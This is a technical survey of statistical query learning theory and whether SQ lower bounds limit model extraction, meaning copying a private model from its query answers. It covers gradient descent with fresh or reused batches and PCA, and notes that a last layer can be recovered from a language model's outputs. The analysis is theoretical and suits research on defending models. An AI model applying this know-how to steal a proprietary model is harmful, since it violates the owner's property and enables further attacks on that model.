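# Which learning algorithms fit the statistical query model, and what that implies for model extraction

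## Statistical queries and model extraction: the background

The statistical query (SQ) model comes from computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data and what resources they need. A learning algorithm in this model can query only averages over the data, not individual data points, and each answer has a small error. Many standard methods already work this way or can be rewritten to do so and perform almost as well. Theorists have proved that, for some classes of function, every SQ algorithm needs an enormous number of queries or extremely precise answers.

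In model extraction, an attacker copies a machine learning model that its owner keeps private but lets others use, for instance through a paid online service. The attacker sends inputs, collects the answers and usually trains a new model on them, so a limit on learning algorithms might also limit this kind of theft. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) drew that connection in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* and concluded that most attacks of this type are inefficient against certain deep networks.

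### Learning from labelled examples

The standard setting for such questions is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A target function c gives every input x a label, +1 or −1. The learner knows that c belongs to some class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, but does not know which member it is. The learner receives pairs (x, c(x)), with each x drawn independently from a probability distribution D, and must output a hypothesis h that predicts labels. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a new input x from D.

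A probably approximately correct (PAC) learner must reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately correct" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

A class is efficiently learnable if some algorithm meets this standard in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the length n of the input and the size of the target. The distinction between polynomial and exponential time matters because the two grow at very different rates. For n = 100, n³ is one million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Valiant's definition requires success under every distribution D, but researchers also study learning under one particular distribution, often the uniform one. A class that is hard to learn under one distribution is also hard to learn under Valiant's definition.

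### The statistical query oracle

The SQ model comes from Kearns, in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), who wanted to identify the algorithms that survive wrong labels in their data. Kearns took the examples away from the learner and put an oracle in their place, a black box that answers one type of question. The learner submits a query function q, which turns an input and its label into a number between −1 and 1, together with a tolerance τ. The oracle returns some value v that satisfies

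|v − E[q(x, c(x))]| ≤ τ,

where E stands for the true average over inputs from D. Kearns used query functions with the values 0 and 1, so that each answer estimated a probability. The range from −1 to 1 is the convention in Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, among others.

Suppose q is +1 when the third bit of the input matches the label and −1 when it does not. If the true average is 0.30 and the tolerance is 0.01, the oracle may return anything from 0.29 to 0.31. The error need not be random, so repeating the query and averaging the answers does not guarantee a better estimate, since all the answers may be wrong in the same direction. An SQ algorithm has to succeed whichever permitted answers it gets. The definition needs no δ because the oracle never returns a value outside the permitted range.

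*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020), a survey of the field, lists three conditions for an algorithm to be efficient in this model. The algorithm makes at most polynomially many queries, 1/τ is at most polynomial for the smallest τ it uses, and each query function takes polynomial time to compute. The condition on τ rules out answers so precise that a single one could reveal the whole function. For example, if all possible inputs are numbered and q is the label multiplied by 2⁻ⁱ on input number i, then under the uniform distribution the binary digits of q's exact average encode every label.

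An example from Kearns shows the limits of the statistical query model. The target is a conjunction, which labels an example positive exactly when k particular variables, out of n, all equal 1. An algorithm that David Haussler published in 1988 begins by eliminating every variable that equals 0 in any positive example, since that variable can't be in the conjunction. Because a single example can eliminate a variable, this step requires distinguishing a probability of exactly zero from a very small one, which statistical queries can't do at any reasonable tolerance. Kearns's version estimates how often each variable equals 0 among positive examples (a ratio of two statistical queries) and eliminates only those whose estimate exceeds a small threshold. Any remaining variables that aren't in the conjunction almost always equal 1 on positive examples, so they do little harm. Kearns's bound on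 the number of examples grows with k³, compared with k for Haussler's.

Conversions like this one are common. Reyzin lists many methods that researchers have implemented with statistical queries, including gradient descent, support vector machines, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. Only a few on the list resist conversion, chiefly variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing. Lower bounds for SQ algorithms attract attention outside pure theory because they apply to so many methods. But a program that goes by one of those names is not necessarily an SQ algorithm without modification, as Haussler's first step shows.

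### What an answer costs in examples

No real oracle exists. Somebody with labelled examples can imitate one by averaging q over a sample, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the size the sample needs. For values between −1 and 1, the probability that the average over m independent examples misses the true average by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−mτ²/2). If an algorithm has k queries, all fixed in advance, one sample can serve them all. The probability that any of the k averages misses is at most k times as large, and it stays below δ when

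m ≥ (2/τ²) · ln(2k/δ).

Take 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure. Then 2/τ² is 20,000, ln(40,000) is about 10.6, and about 212,000 examples suffice. Other combinations show how unevenly the number of queries and the tolerance affect the bill:

| Queries, fixed in advance | Tolerance | Examples that suffice (5% chance of failure) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 74,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 212,000 |
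| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 350,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 21.2 million |

Asking a thousand times as many queries increases the sample size in the third row by about two thirds, while requiring ten times the precision increases it a hundredfold.

All this assumes that the query functions do not depend on the sample. Most learning algorithms violate that assumption because they choose each query based on earlier answers. In the extreme case, a learner uses those answers to work out which inputs are in the sample, then submits a query function that equals 1 on exactly those inputs and 0 elsewhere. The function's sample average is 1, even though its true average may be close to 0. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this can happen after a single round of adaptation, because a number of fixed queries proportional to the sample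 size is enough to reconstruct nearly the whole sample.

The simple, safe choice is to draw fresh examples for every query. In the example above, this multiplies the number of examples by 1,000, to 212 million. Fresh examples for every query are often unnecessary. When the queries come in rounds, and each round depends only on the results of earlier rounds, one fresh sample per round is enough. Ten rounds of 100 queries would need about 2.1 million examples for the same tolerance and chance of failure. Kearns's algorithm for conjunctions does this in its second half, where it draws a new sample for each variable it adds.

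Adding random noise to every answer also reduces the number of examples needed, because it hides the quirks of the sample from whoever designs the next query. Dwork and colleagues used this technique to reduce the growth from k to roughly √k. According to *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017), later work brought the requirement to about √k/τ² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and growth with √k is unavoidable in the worst case. For 1,000 queries, √k is about 32, so this method can need far fewer examples than drawing fresh ones for each query, although the constants omitted from these formulas matter at this scale.

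An SQ algorithm therefore has three separate measures of efficiency: the number of queries, the tolerance, and the number of examples needed to imitate the oracle. Feldman calls the first query complexity and measures the second by estimation complexity, 1/τ², which is roughly the number of examples needed for a single answer. Lower bounds in the SQ model usually show that an algorithm must either make very many queries or use a very small tolerance. Of these, only a small tolerance directly increases the number of examples needed. An algorithm that makes an astronomical number of queries at a moderate tolerance may need few examples but still take too long to be useful. A variant of the model, the honest SQ oracle, draws a fresh sample for each query and returns the plain average. Reyzin gives a lower bound on the total number of examples for that variant, but it holds because the oracle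 never reuses an example.

In work on extraction, "query" instead means one input sent to the model under attack. Each input yields one labelled example, so the attacker's queries correspond to the examples of learning theory. A single statistical query may use hundreds of thousands of these examples.

### Correlational queries

Many lower bounds are easiest to prove for correlational queries, a narrower type of query that returns only the average product of a chosen function g and the label, E[g(x)c(x)], again to within τ. This average is 1 when g and the label always agree, −1 when they always disagree and 0 when they are uncorrelated. *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Feldman, 2002) introduced the restriction.

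When the labels are +1 and −1 and the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, the restriction costs almost nothing. For each x, the factor (1 + c(x))/2 is 1 if the label is +1 and 0 otherwise, and (1 − c(x))/2 does the reverse. Any query function can therefore be split as

q(x, c(x)) = q(x, 1)·(1 + c(x))/2 + q(x, −1)·(1 − c(x))/2.

Multiplying out and averaging gives

E[q(x, c(x))] = ½E[q(x, 1)c(x)] − ½E[q(x, −1)c(x)] + ½E[q(x, 1)] + ½E[q(x, −1)].

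The first two terms are correlational queries. The last two do not involve the target, so the learner can compute them from the distribution or estimate them from unlabelled inputs. If those two are exact and each correlational answer is within τ, the total is also within τ, because each error is halved. So a proof that correlational queries cannot learn a class of ±1-valued functions under a known distribution also applies to statistical queries, with small changes in the constants.

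Both conditions matter. Reyzin cites a 2011 result by Vitaly Feldman that correlational queries are strictly weaker than general statistical queries when a learner must succeed under every distribution without knowing which one it faces. Such a learner can learn half-spaces (functions that split the inputs by a flat boundary) with general statistical queries but not with correlational ones. The algebra also fails when the label can take many values, because q then no longer splits into two cases. The identity therefore does not cover models that return a real number instead of a yes or no, as the models that attackers copy often do.

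### Model extraction

The model under attack is the victim. Jagielski and colleagues treat it as an oracle, too: the attacker chooses an input and gets an answer, without any view of the weights inside. A typical classifier first computes one raw number for each possible class. These numbers are its logits. A fixed formula, the softmax, then turns them into positive scores that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. The owner decides how much of this to release. The victim may return

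- only the label,
- the label and its score,
- the scores of the few highest-ranked classes,
- the scores of all classes, or
- the logits.

Each item on the list gives the attacker at least as much to work with as the one before.

Attackers also have different goals. A thief who wants to avoid the expense of building a model cares about accuracy, which is how often the copy gives the right answer on the task. An attacker who plans further attacks, such as crafting inputs that fool the victim model, needs fidelity, which means that the copy agrees with the victim on inputs from some distribution, even where the victim is wrong. The two goals conflict whenever the victim makes mistakes. If the victim misclassifies 10 of 100 test images, a copy that repeats all ten errors has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a copy that classifies every image correctly has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

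Functional equivalence, the strictest of the three goals that Jagielski and colleagues consider realistic, requires the copy to agree with the victim on every possible input. Recovering the victim's exact weights would be stricter still, but for common networks that is impossible from answers alone. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it changes none of the network's answers.

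Even functional equivalence can be infeasible for reasons unrelated to statistical queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output 0 everywhere except inside one tiny box. If each input feature has p possible values and the box restricts k features, an attacker may need about pᵏ queries to find it, even with access to logits. For 8-bit pixels and k = 4, that is more than four billion queries. Yet a copy that always outputs 0 would have nearly perfect fidelity on uniformly random inputs, so how hard a victim is to extract depends heavily on the goal.

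The attacks fall into two broad families. In learning-based extraction, the attacker gathers inputs, has the victim model label them and trains a new model on the results, normally with gradient descent. The procedure is much the same for any victim architecture. In direct recovery, the attacker computes the victim's weights from its outputs without training, which requires detailed knowledge of the architecture and carefully chosen inputs. Jagielski and colleagues built attacks of both types and used the SQ model to explain why learning-based attacks have difficulty achieving high fidelity.

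### The inference from hardness to extraction

Jagielski and colleagues start from a 2019 theorem on random deep networks by Abhimanyu Das and co-authors. They summarise it as showing that extraction methods that can be written as statistical query (SQ) algorithms need a number of samples exponential in the network's depth to achieve fidelity. SQ algorithms, as they describe them, access data only through noisy aggregate statistics; their examples are stochastic gradient descent and principal component analysis. They infer that "most learning-based approaches to model extraction will inherit this inefficiency", and add that an attack that needs few samples must either make assumptions that distinguish the victim from a deep random network or access data without statistical queries.

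One question about any particular attack is whether the attacker's method fits the SQ model. Jagielski and colleagues say that their direct attack does not, because it compares the network's behaviour on either side of a single boundary, which averages do not reveal. Training on the victim's answers looks closer to the SQ model, but the training program has access to individual examples. Whether it uses only their averages, and how precisely, depends on the details. The attacker can also choose the inputs, because the victim labels any input it receives. Learning theorists call this form of access membership queries. Kearns's oracle instead averages over one fixed distribution. Bshouty and Feldman studied an intermediate form of access, the extended statistical query, in which the learner picks the distribution for the average. They found that it could replace membership queries in an important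 algorithm for learning decision trees.

The victim model may also be easier to learn than an SQ lower bound suggests. Such a bound applies to a whole class of functions under a stated distribution, and does not establish how hard any one member is for an attacker who knows something more about it. A commercial image classifier is very different from a network with random weights. Its owner most likely trained it by gradient descent on labelled data, so a method of the kind the theorem is meant to constrain has already reached the victim's accuracy. That is a reason to doubt that matching this accuracy is exponentially hard for an attacker with similar data. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that fidelity is exponentially hard, because the owner never had to reproduce another model's mistakes.

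## Gradient descent: when it is an SQ algorithm and when it is not

Gradient descent trains a model in small steps, each changing the parameters in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. The loss, ℓ, measures how far a prediction is from the label. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a small batch of examples, and Jagielski and colleagues gave it as an example of an SQ algorithm. Whether it is one depends on the batch size, the precision of the arithmetic and whether training reuses examples.

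### A gradient step as statistical queries

Let f_w be a model with p parameters, w₁ to w_p. One step of gradient descent replaces each parameter w_j by

w_j − η · E[∂ℓ(f_w(x), y)/∂w_j],

where y is the label of x and η is the learning rate. The derivative inside the average depends on one labelled example and on the current parameters, which the learner knows. Once the learner has scaled it to lie between −1 and 1, it is a query function. One step therefore takes p queries, and T steps take Tp. A network with ten million parameters that trains for 100,000 steps asks 10¹² queries.

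Momentum and Adam refine gradient descent by combining current and past gradients. This only processes the query answers further, so it needs no additional queries. Batch normalisation fits the SQ model less well because it rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the whole batch, so the derivative for one example depends on the others.

### How the label enters the gradient

For the squared loss, ½(f_w(x) − y)², the derivative is

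f_w(x) · ∂f_w(x)/∂w_j − y · ∂f_w(x)/∂w_j.

The learner can average the part without y over unlabelled inputs. The other part is the label times a function of the input, and its average is a correlational query. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to connect gradient descent with correlational queries. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) likewise counts one correlational query per parameter.

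Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same property. Let z₁ to z_K be the logits for K classes and y₁ to y_K the label, written either as a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere or as the scores that a victim model returned. The y_i add up to 1, so cross-entropy after a softmax simplifies to

ln(Σ exp(z_i)) − Σ y_i z_i.

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to z_i is s_i − y_i, where s_i is the model's softmax score for class i. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to w_j is the sum over the classes of (s_i − y_i) · ∂z_i/∂w_j. The label again enters linearly, so one correlational query per class is enough to get the part of this derivative that depends on the label.

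The derivative of the absolute error |f_w(x) − y| contains the sign of f_w(x) − y, which is not linear in y. This nonlinearity matters only when the labels can take more than two values.

Both derivations also assume that the current parameters do not depend on the examples in the average. That is true only if every step uses fresh examples.

### Convex problems

In a convex problem, such as least-squares or logistic regression, the average loss never curves downwards, so every local minimum is a global one. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala (2015) proved in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the standard gradient methods for convex problems perform almost as well when they run on statistical queries.

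The obstacle was the number of parameters, p. Gradient methods usually need the gradient's error vector to be short, but if each of the p derivatives has an error of τ, that vector can have length τ√p. To keep the length below ε, a learner that queries one coordinate at a time needs τ = ε/√p, and therefore about p/ε² examples per answer. For p = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is a million examples. If no individual gradient is longer than 1, averaging the gradients of roughly 100 examples achieves the same accuracy.

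Feldman and colleagues closed this gap by having the learner query different coordinates. They use Kashin's representation to write the gradient as a combination of 2p fixed vectors, with every coefficient below about 1/√p. The learner can then multiply each coefficient by √p before querying it and divide the answer by √p, which also divides the error by √p. A tolerance of about ε is therefore enough, whatever the number of parameters.

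Suppose no example's gradient is longer than L and the search region has radius R. Mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, then comes within ε of the minimum using about p·(LR/ε)² queries, each needing about (LR/ε)² examples to answer. Algorithms with direct access to examples also need on the order of (LR/ε)² examples. An attacker copying a logistic regression model would therefore lose little by using only statistical queries. These guarantees do not extend to neural networks, because their loss is generally not convex.

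### Batch size against precision

A real training program averages the gradient over b examples instead of the whole distribution. The result is usually close enough to the true average to be a valid answer to a statistical query at some tolerance. But it is an exact function of those b examples, and its last digits carry information about individual examples that an SQ oracle could withhold. Rounding determines how much of that information the learner gets.

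Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out the consequences. Their inputs are strings of n bits, and the labels are 0 or 1. At each step the program draws a fresh batch, clips every derivative to the range from −1 to 1, averages over the batch and rounds each coordinate to a multiple of ρ, the gradient precision. The rounded value may differ from the batch average by up to 3ρ/4, and the training method must succeed whichever permitted rounding it gets. They proved two main results:

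- If b·ρ² > C·log(Tp/δ), for a certain constant C, then some SQ algorithm does as well as stochastic gradient descent on every distribution, up to an additional error of δ. It uses Tp queries with a tolerance of ρ/8.
- If ρ < 1/(8b), then stochastic gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. For an algorithm that uses m examples, there is a model on which gradient descent does as well, up to an additional error of δ, in a number of steps proportional to mn/δ. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, a neural network of polynomial size can serve as the model.

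The regimes differ in power because some classes, such as parity functions, are easy to learn from examples but not from statistical queries. Gradient descent is at least as powerful as SQ learning at any batch size, since it can simulate an SQ algorithm of tolerance τ if ρ = τ/16.

The proof of the SQ bound uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that, except with probability at most 2Tp·exp(−bρ²/128), the batch average lies within ρ/8 of the true average for all Tp derivatives at once. When it does, an SQ answer with tolerance ρ/8 lies within ρ/4 of the batch average. Rounding that answer to the nearest multiple of ρ gives a value that the training program could have produced itself. An SQ algorithm can therefore run the whole training procedure using these rounded answers. The constants in the proof give the condition b·ρ² ≥ 128·ln(4Tp/δ).

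For a common batch size of 256, the universal regime begins below ρ = 1/(8 × 256) = 1/2048. At that precision, 1/ρ² is about 4.2 million, and the SQ regime needs batches larger than that by the logarithmic factor and the constant. With ten million parameters, 100,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 34, and the requirement comes to 18 billion examples per batch. Between the two regimes Abbe and colleagues do not know what gradient descent can do. The table applies the same assumptions to other batch sizes:

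| Batch size | Can imitate any learner if ρ is below | No stronger than SQ if ρ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1/2,048 | never (the formula gives 4.1) |
| 65,536 | 1/524,288 | 0.26 |
| 1,048,576 | 1/8,388,608 | 0.064 |

"Never" appears in the first row because a rounding error larger than 1 makes no sense for numbers between −1 and 1. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 significant binary digits, far more than the 12 that a batch of 256 requires. The theorem's fixed grid only roughly models floating-point rounding, which is finer for small numbers than for large ones. Even so, ordinary training is far from the conditions under which the theorem makes it an SQ algorithm. The theorem also concerns the error that gradient descent can guarantee under the worst permitted rounding, and real rounding is not adversarial.

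### Recovering one example from batch averages

The universal regime depends on a procedure that recovers a complete example from averages. Each example is a string of n + 1 bits, with the label first. The average of a 0-or-1 query over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so an answer with an error below 1/(2b) can be rounded to the exact value, then multiplied by b to count the examples for which the query is 1. The condition ρ < 1/(8b) is stricter because converting queries into gradients loses a factor of 4.

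The procedure maintains a prefix, which is empty at the start. In each round it takes a fresh batch and asks how many examples begin with the prefix and, for each later position, how many of those have a 1 there. What it does next depends on the number of matches:

- With no match, it tries again on a new batch.
- With exactly one match, the later counts are that example's remaining bits, and the procedure returns the example.
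- With several matches, it extends the prefix by one bit. It chooses 1 with a probability equal to the share of matching examples that have a 1 in the next position. If the prefix is now n + 1 bits long, it returns the prefix.

Suppose b = 4, n = 3, and three of the four labels in the first batch are 1. The procedure chooses 1 with probability 3/4, and say it does. In the second batch, two examples begin with 1, and one of them has a 1 in the next position, so the procedure tosses a fair coin. The coin gives 0, and the prefix becomes 10. In the third batch, only one example begins with 10, and the counts for the last two positions are 1 and 0. The procedure therefore returns 1010, which is the input 010 with the label 1.

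The result has the same distribution as an ordinary random example. Each new bit has the right distribution given the bits before it, because among examples that match the prefix, the expected share with a 1 in the next position equals the true probability of a 1 there. Abbe and colleagues prove that the procedure takes at most 10(n + 1) rounds on average. For n = 1,000 and b = 256, this bound is about 10,000 batches, or 2.6 million examples, to recover one example.

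Gradient descent can implement these queries if the model has the right form. For a list of queries Φ(x) about examples labeled 0, the model is f_w(x) = 1 − ⟨Φ(x), w⟩, where the angle brackets denote an inner product. It starts at w = 0, so it predicts 1 for every input, and under the squared loss only examples labeled 0 contribute to the gradient. One step with a learning rate of 1 sets w to the batch average of Φ(x) over those examples, with the others counting as zero. The weights now store the answers, and the rest of the network computes the next queries from them. These queries are correlational, since the loss is squared and the batches are fresh. The extra power comes entirely from the batch averages being exact.

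### Training on the same examples at every step

Full-batch gradient descent averages over the same m examples at every step, which makes recovery easier. The procedure counts how many examples have a 1 in the first position, splits them into two groups, and repeats this within each group for the next position. It always recovers all m examples within m(n + 1) queries. Full-batch gradient descent can therefore imitate any algorithm that uses m examples if ρ < 1/(8m). For a million examples, this requires 23 binary digits of precision.

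The condition for the SQ regime becomes much harder to meet:

m·ρ² > C·(Tp·log(1/ρ) + log(1/δ)).

The product Tp is now outside the logarithm because each step depends on earlier answers about the same examples. The proof has to allow for every possible sequence of answers, and the number of sequences is exponential in Tp. With Tp = 10¹², no existing dataset is nearly large enough. Most practical training draws random batches from a fixed dataset. Abbe and colleagues expect similar theorems for this case but do not work them out.

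### The objection from specially built networks

The networks in these proofs are not used in practice. Their starting weights encode the algorithm that gradient descent will imitate and a clock that counts the steps. Their activation function has five linear pieces, including a flat one that stops the encoded program from drifting during training. Abbe and colleagues raise this objection themselves and doubt that modern deep learning resembles their constructions. They also cite a 2021 result by Eran Malach and co-authors that requiring a network's output to start close to zero can significantly change what gradient descent can learn.

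The theorem supplies a different network for each learning algorithm. A single network that learned everything learnable would contradict standard cryptographic assumptions. The construction also doesn't give an attacker a new method, because anyone who knows an efficient way to copy the victim can run it directly on the examples. But it does show that an SQ lower bound doesn't necessarily apply to an attack just because the attack uses stochastic gradient descent, which undermines one step in the argument from SQ lower bounds to extraction. The theorem is not evidence that an ordinary network with random starting weights can beat an SQ lower bound.

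Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved hardness for such networks without using the SQ model, in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*. They study plain stochastic gradient descent with one fresh example per step. The target is sin(⟨u, x⟩), where x has n independent Gaussian coordinates and u is an unknown vector of length √n. SQ theory predicts that such rapidly oscillating functions are exponentially hard to learn. They show that, for large enough n, the loss of a two-layer network with random starting weights hardly changes for exp(n^(1/3)) steps, provided the learning rate is at most 1/n. The true gradient is much smaller than the variation between examples, so the weights move almost as they would in a random walk. In high dimensions, such a walk rarely lines up with any one direction.

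They also list problems where SQ reasoning overestimates the difficulty. In one, the label equals one of n input bits, and the learner must find which one. Stochastic gradient descent on a sparsely connected two-layer network needs about log n steps. But any algorithm needs at least τ²n/2 queries if the oracle returns vectors and may err by a Euclidean distance of τ. The mismatch comes from measuring the error by its Euclidean length, as in the convex case. If each coordinate has its own tolerance, as in the model of Abbe and colleagues, n queries with a tolerance of 0.4 identify the bit, because the label has a correlation of 1 with the right bit and 0 with all others.

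### Functions of one hidden direction

Researchers know most about ordinary networks in the case of single-index models, functions that depend on the input only through one hidden direction:

y = g(⟨θ, x⟩).

Here θ is an unknown vector of length 1, and x again has n independent Gaussian coordinates. A victim with a single hidden unit would have this form. A number of examples proportional to n contains enough information to find θ, but gradient descent may need many more, depending on g.

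The relevant property of g is its information exponent, the smallest k ≥ 1 for which the average of g(z)·He_k(z) is not zero when z is Gaussian. Here He_k is the k-th Hermite polynomial. These polynomials begin with He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, and are uncorrelated with one another when z is Gaussian. The information exponent is 1 for g(z) = z, 2 for z² and 3 for He₃.

A random starting vector has an inner product, or overlap, with θ of about 1/√n. The average gradient pulls the weights towards θ with a strength proportional to the overlap raised to the power k − 1, or about n^(−(k−1)/2), while the noise from a single example has roughly constant size. Over T steps, the total pull grows in proportion to T and the total noise in proportion to √T, so the pull overtakes the noise after about n^(k−1) steps. Gérard Ben Arous and co-authors proved this in 2021 for a simplified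 algorithm that keeps the weights at a fixed length. Barzilai and Shamir have since shown that plain stochastic gradient descent also needs at least about that many fresh examples on the correlation loss, which keeps only the label-dependent part of the squared loss.

Lee and colleagues report that a learner limited to correlational queries needs either a tolerance of about n^(−k/4) or exponentially many queries. An average over m examples has an error of about 1/√m, so this lower bound suggests a requirement of n^(k/2) examples. The conversion is a rule of thumb, because the errors in a real sample are not adversarial. For He₃ and n = 5,000, it suggests about 350,000 examples, while training on fresh examples would need on the order of 25 million.

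### Using the same batch twice

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, found that gradient descent can do far better if it takes two steps on the same batch. With n = 5,000 and only 15,000 examples of He₃, a ReLU network gained a clear overlap with the hidden direction in two such steps, but learned nothing when each step used a new batch. Their proof refuted a 2023 conjecture by Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors that reuse could improve training only as far as the correlational bound.

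Lee and colleagues explain the effect with a single unit σ(⟨w, x⟩) that starts at w = 0. Consider only the part of the gradient that involves the label. After one step on the example (x, y), the weights are

w = η·σ′(0)·y·x.

A second step on the same example adds

η·y·σ′(⟨w, x⟩)·x = η·y·σ′(η·σ′(0)·‖x‖²·y)·x.

The label now also appears inside σ′, so the update is no longer linear in y. Since ‖x‖² is about n, a learning rate near 1/n makes the term inside σ′ large enough to notice. If the second step used a fresh example, ⟨w, x⟩ would be only about 1/√n and would contain the old label instead of the new one.

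He₃ shows why this helps. Expanding σ′ as a power series turns the update into a sum of terms in y·x, y²·x, y³·x and so on. For y = He₃(⟨θ, x⟩), the averages of y·x and y²·x are both zero, but the average of y³·x is 324·θ, so cubing the label reduces the information exponent from 3 to 1. If the activation function produces a y³ term with the right sign, the second step moves the weights towards the hidden direction.

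In 2024, Alex Damian and co-authors introduced the generative exponent, k*, which is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can achieve. It plays the same role for general statistical queries as the information exponent does for correlational ones. By the same rule of thumb, an efficient SQ algorithm needs about n^(k*/2) examples, and at least n. Every polynomial has a k* of at most 2, however high its information exponent.

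A network can overlap clearly with θ and still not copy the function accurately. Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained on reused batches can reach a low error on any polynomial g with about n examples, up to logarithmic factors. For other functions, their bound is the larger of n and n^(k*−1). The theorem covers a version of gradient descent that trains one layer at a time, on networks with polynomial activation functions. In their experiment, a ReLU network with 1,024 units also learned He₃ from roughly n examples when training reused them. Training on fresh examples did not find the direction even with on the order of n² examples.

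These results beat the bound for correlational queries but not the bound for general statistical queries. Reusing data lets gradient descent make queries about transformed labels, but any SQ algorithm can make such queries, so the bound set by the generative exponent still applies. The improvement requires labels with more than two values. Any function of a ±1 label y can be written as a + b·y, so transforming the label cannot lower the exponent. A victim model that returns logits is therefore more exposed to this effect than one that returns only yes or no.

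### Learning rates, symmetry and many directions

Other loss functions can also get past the correlational bound, without reusing examples. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) credits Nirmit Joshi, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Nathan Srebro with showing this in 2024.

Tsiolis and colleagues study how the learning rate affects an algorithm that updates the output layer and then the hidden layer on the same example, which brings y² into the update. For He₃, the algorithm needs about n² examples if the output layer's learning rate is 1/√n or less, but only about n, up to logarithmic factors, if that rate is close to a constant. Taking two steps on the same batch leads to a similar transition. This may explain why, as they note, the best guarantees for full-batch gradient flow (the limit of infinitely small steps) still depend on the information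 exponent even though it reuses all its data.

A second step does not help with even functions such as z². The inputs x and −x have the same label, so no transformation of the label is correlated with x, and the generative exponent is at least 2. One pass over fresh data needs about n·log n examples. In *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that many passes over the same data do not remove the logarithm for z² under the correlation loss, but do remove it if the function is cut off at large values. At n = 5,000 the logarithm is about 8.5, so the saving is modest. They also point out that the earlier two-step algorithms are equivalent to training on fresh examples with a modified loss.

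Real victim models have many hidden units, and reuse may help much less with them. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) considers sums of polynomials in many hidden directions, where the number of directions grows as a power of n. Although each polynomial alone has a generative exponent of at most 2, even general SQ algorithms can need a number of examples that grows as an arbitrarily high power of n to learn the sum, depending on the polynomials.

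An attacker usually has the victim label a fixed set of inputs, then trains on those labels in random batches over many passes. None of these lower bounds covers that procedure under realistic conditions. Barzilai and Shamir assume a fresh example at every step and leave other gradient-based methods to future work, while the full-batch theorem of Abbe and colleagues requires impossibly large datasets. The work on reused batches also doesn't show an ordinary network beating the general SQ bound for single-index models.

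## Principal component analysis and other methods built on sums

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Analysts use it to compress inputs with many coordinates into a few numbers. Jagielski and colleagues also counted it as an SQ algorithm. PCA uses no labels, so its query functions depend only on the input x. An attacker who runs PCA on inputs alone sends nothing to the victim model. However, a related computation on a language model's answers can recover the model's last layer.

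### PCA from averages of products

Let each input have n coordinates between −1 and 1. The covariance of coordinates i and j measures how far they rise and fall together:

E[x_i x_j] − E[x_i]·E[x_j].

Every term is an average over the data, so PCA takes four steps in the SQ model:

1. Query the mean of each coordinate, which takes n queries.
2. Query the average of each product x_i x_j, including the squares, which takes n(n + 1)/2 queries.
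3. Assemble the covariances into an n × n matrix.
4. Compute the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, using no further data.

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. For a covariance matrix, each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector. *Practical Privacy* (Blum, Dwork and colleagues, 2005) described this procedure for databases that return noisy sums. With 100 coordinates, the procedure takes 100 queries for the means and 5,050 for the products. The learner can choose all the queries in advance, so it can use one sample to estimate all the answers.

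Suppose the learner knows that the means are zero and needs to query only the products. The oracle may then change every entry of the matrix by up to τ. If the top eigenvector v has entries of ±0.1, the oracle can add τ wherever v_i v_j is positive and subtract τ wherever it is negative. This raises the variance along v by τ·(Σ|v_i|)² = 100τ, which is the most that such errors can shift any eigenvalue. Keeping the shift to at most 0.01 therefore requires a τ of at most 0.0001, which makes 1/τ² at least 10⁸. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2.4 billion examples are enough to answer all 5,050 queries to within 0.0001, with a 5% chance of failure.

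### Why a real sample does better

Computing the same matrix from a sample takes far fewer examples. Take independent coordinates that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. After m examples, each off-diagonal entry has an error of about 1/√m, and the errors of different entries are uncorrelated. Errors of typical size s with random signs mostly cancel, so they shift the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix by only about 2s√n, compared with sn in the worst case. For n = 100, these shifts are 20s and 100s. Four million examples give s = 0.0005 and a shift of about 0.01, even though the individual entries are five times less accurate than the worst-case calculation requires.

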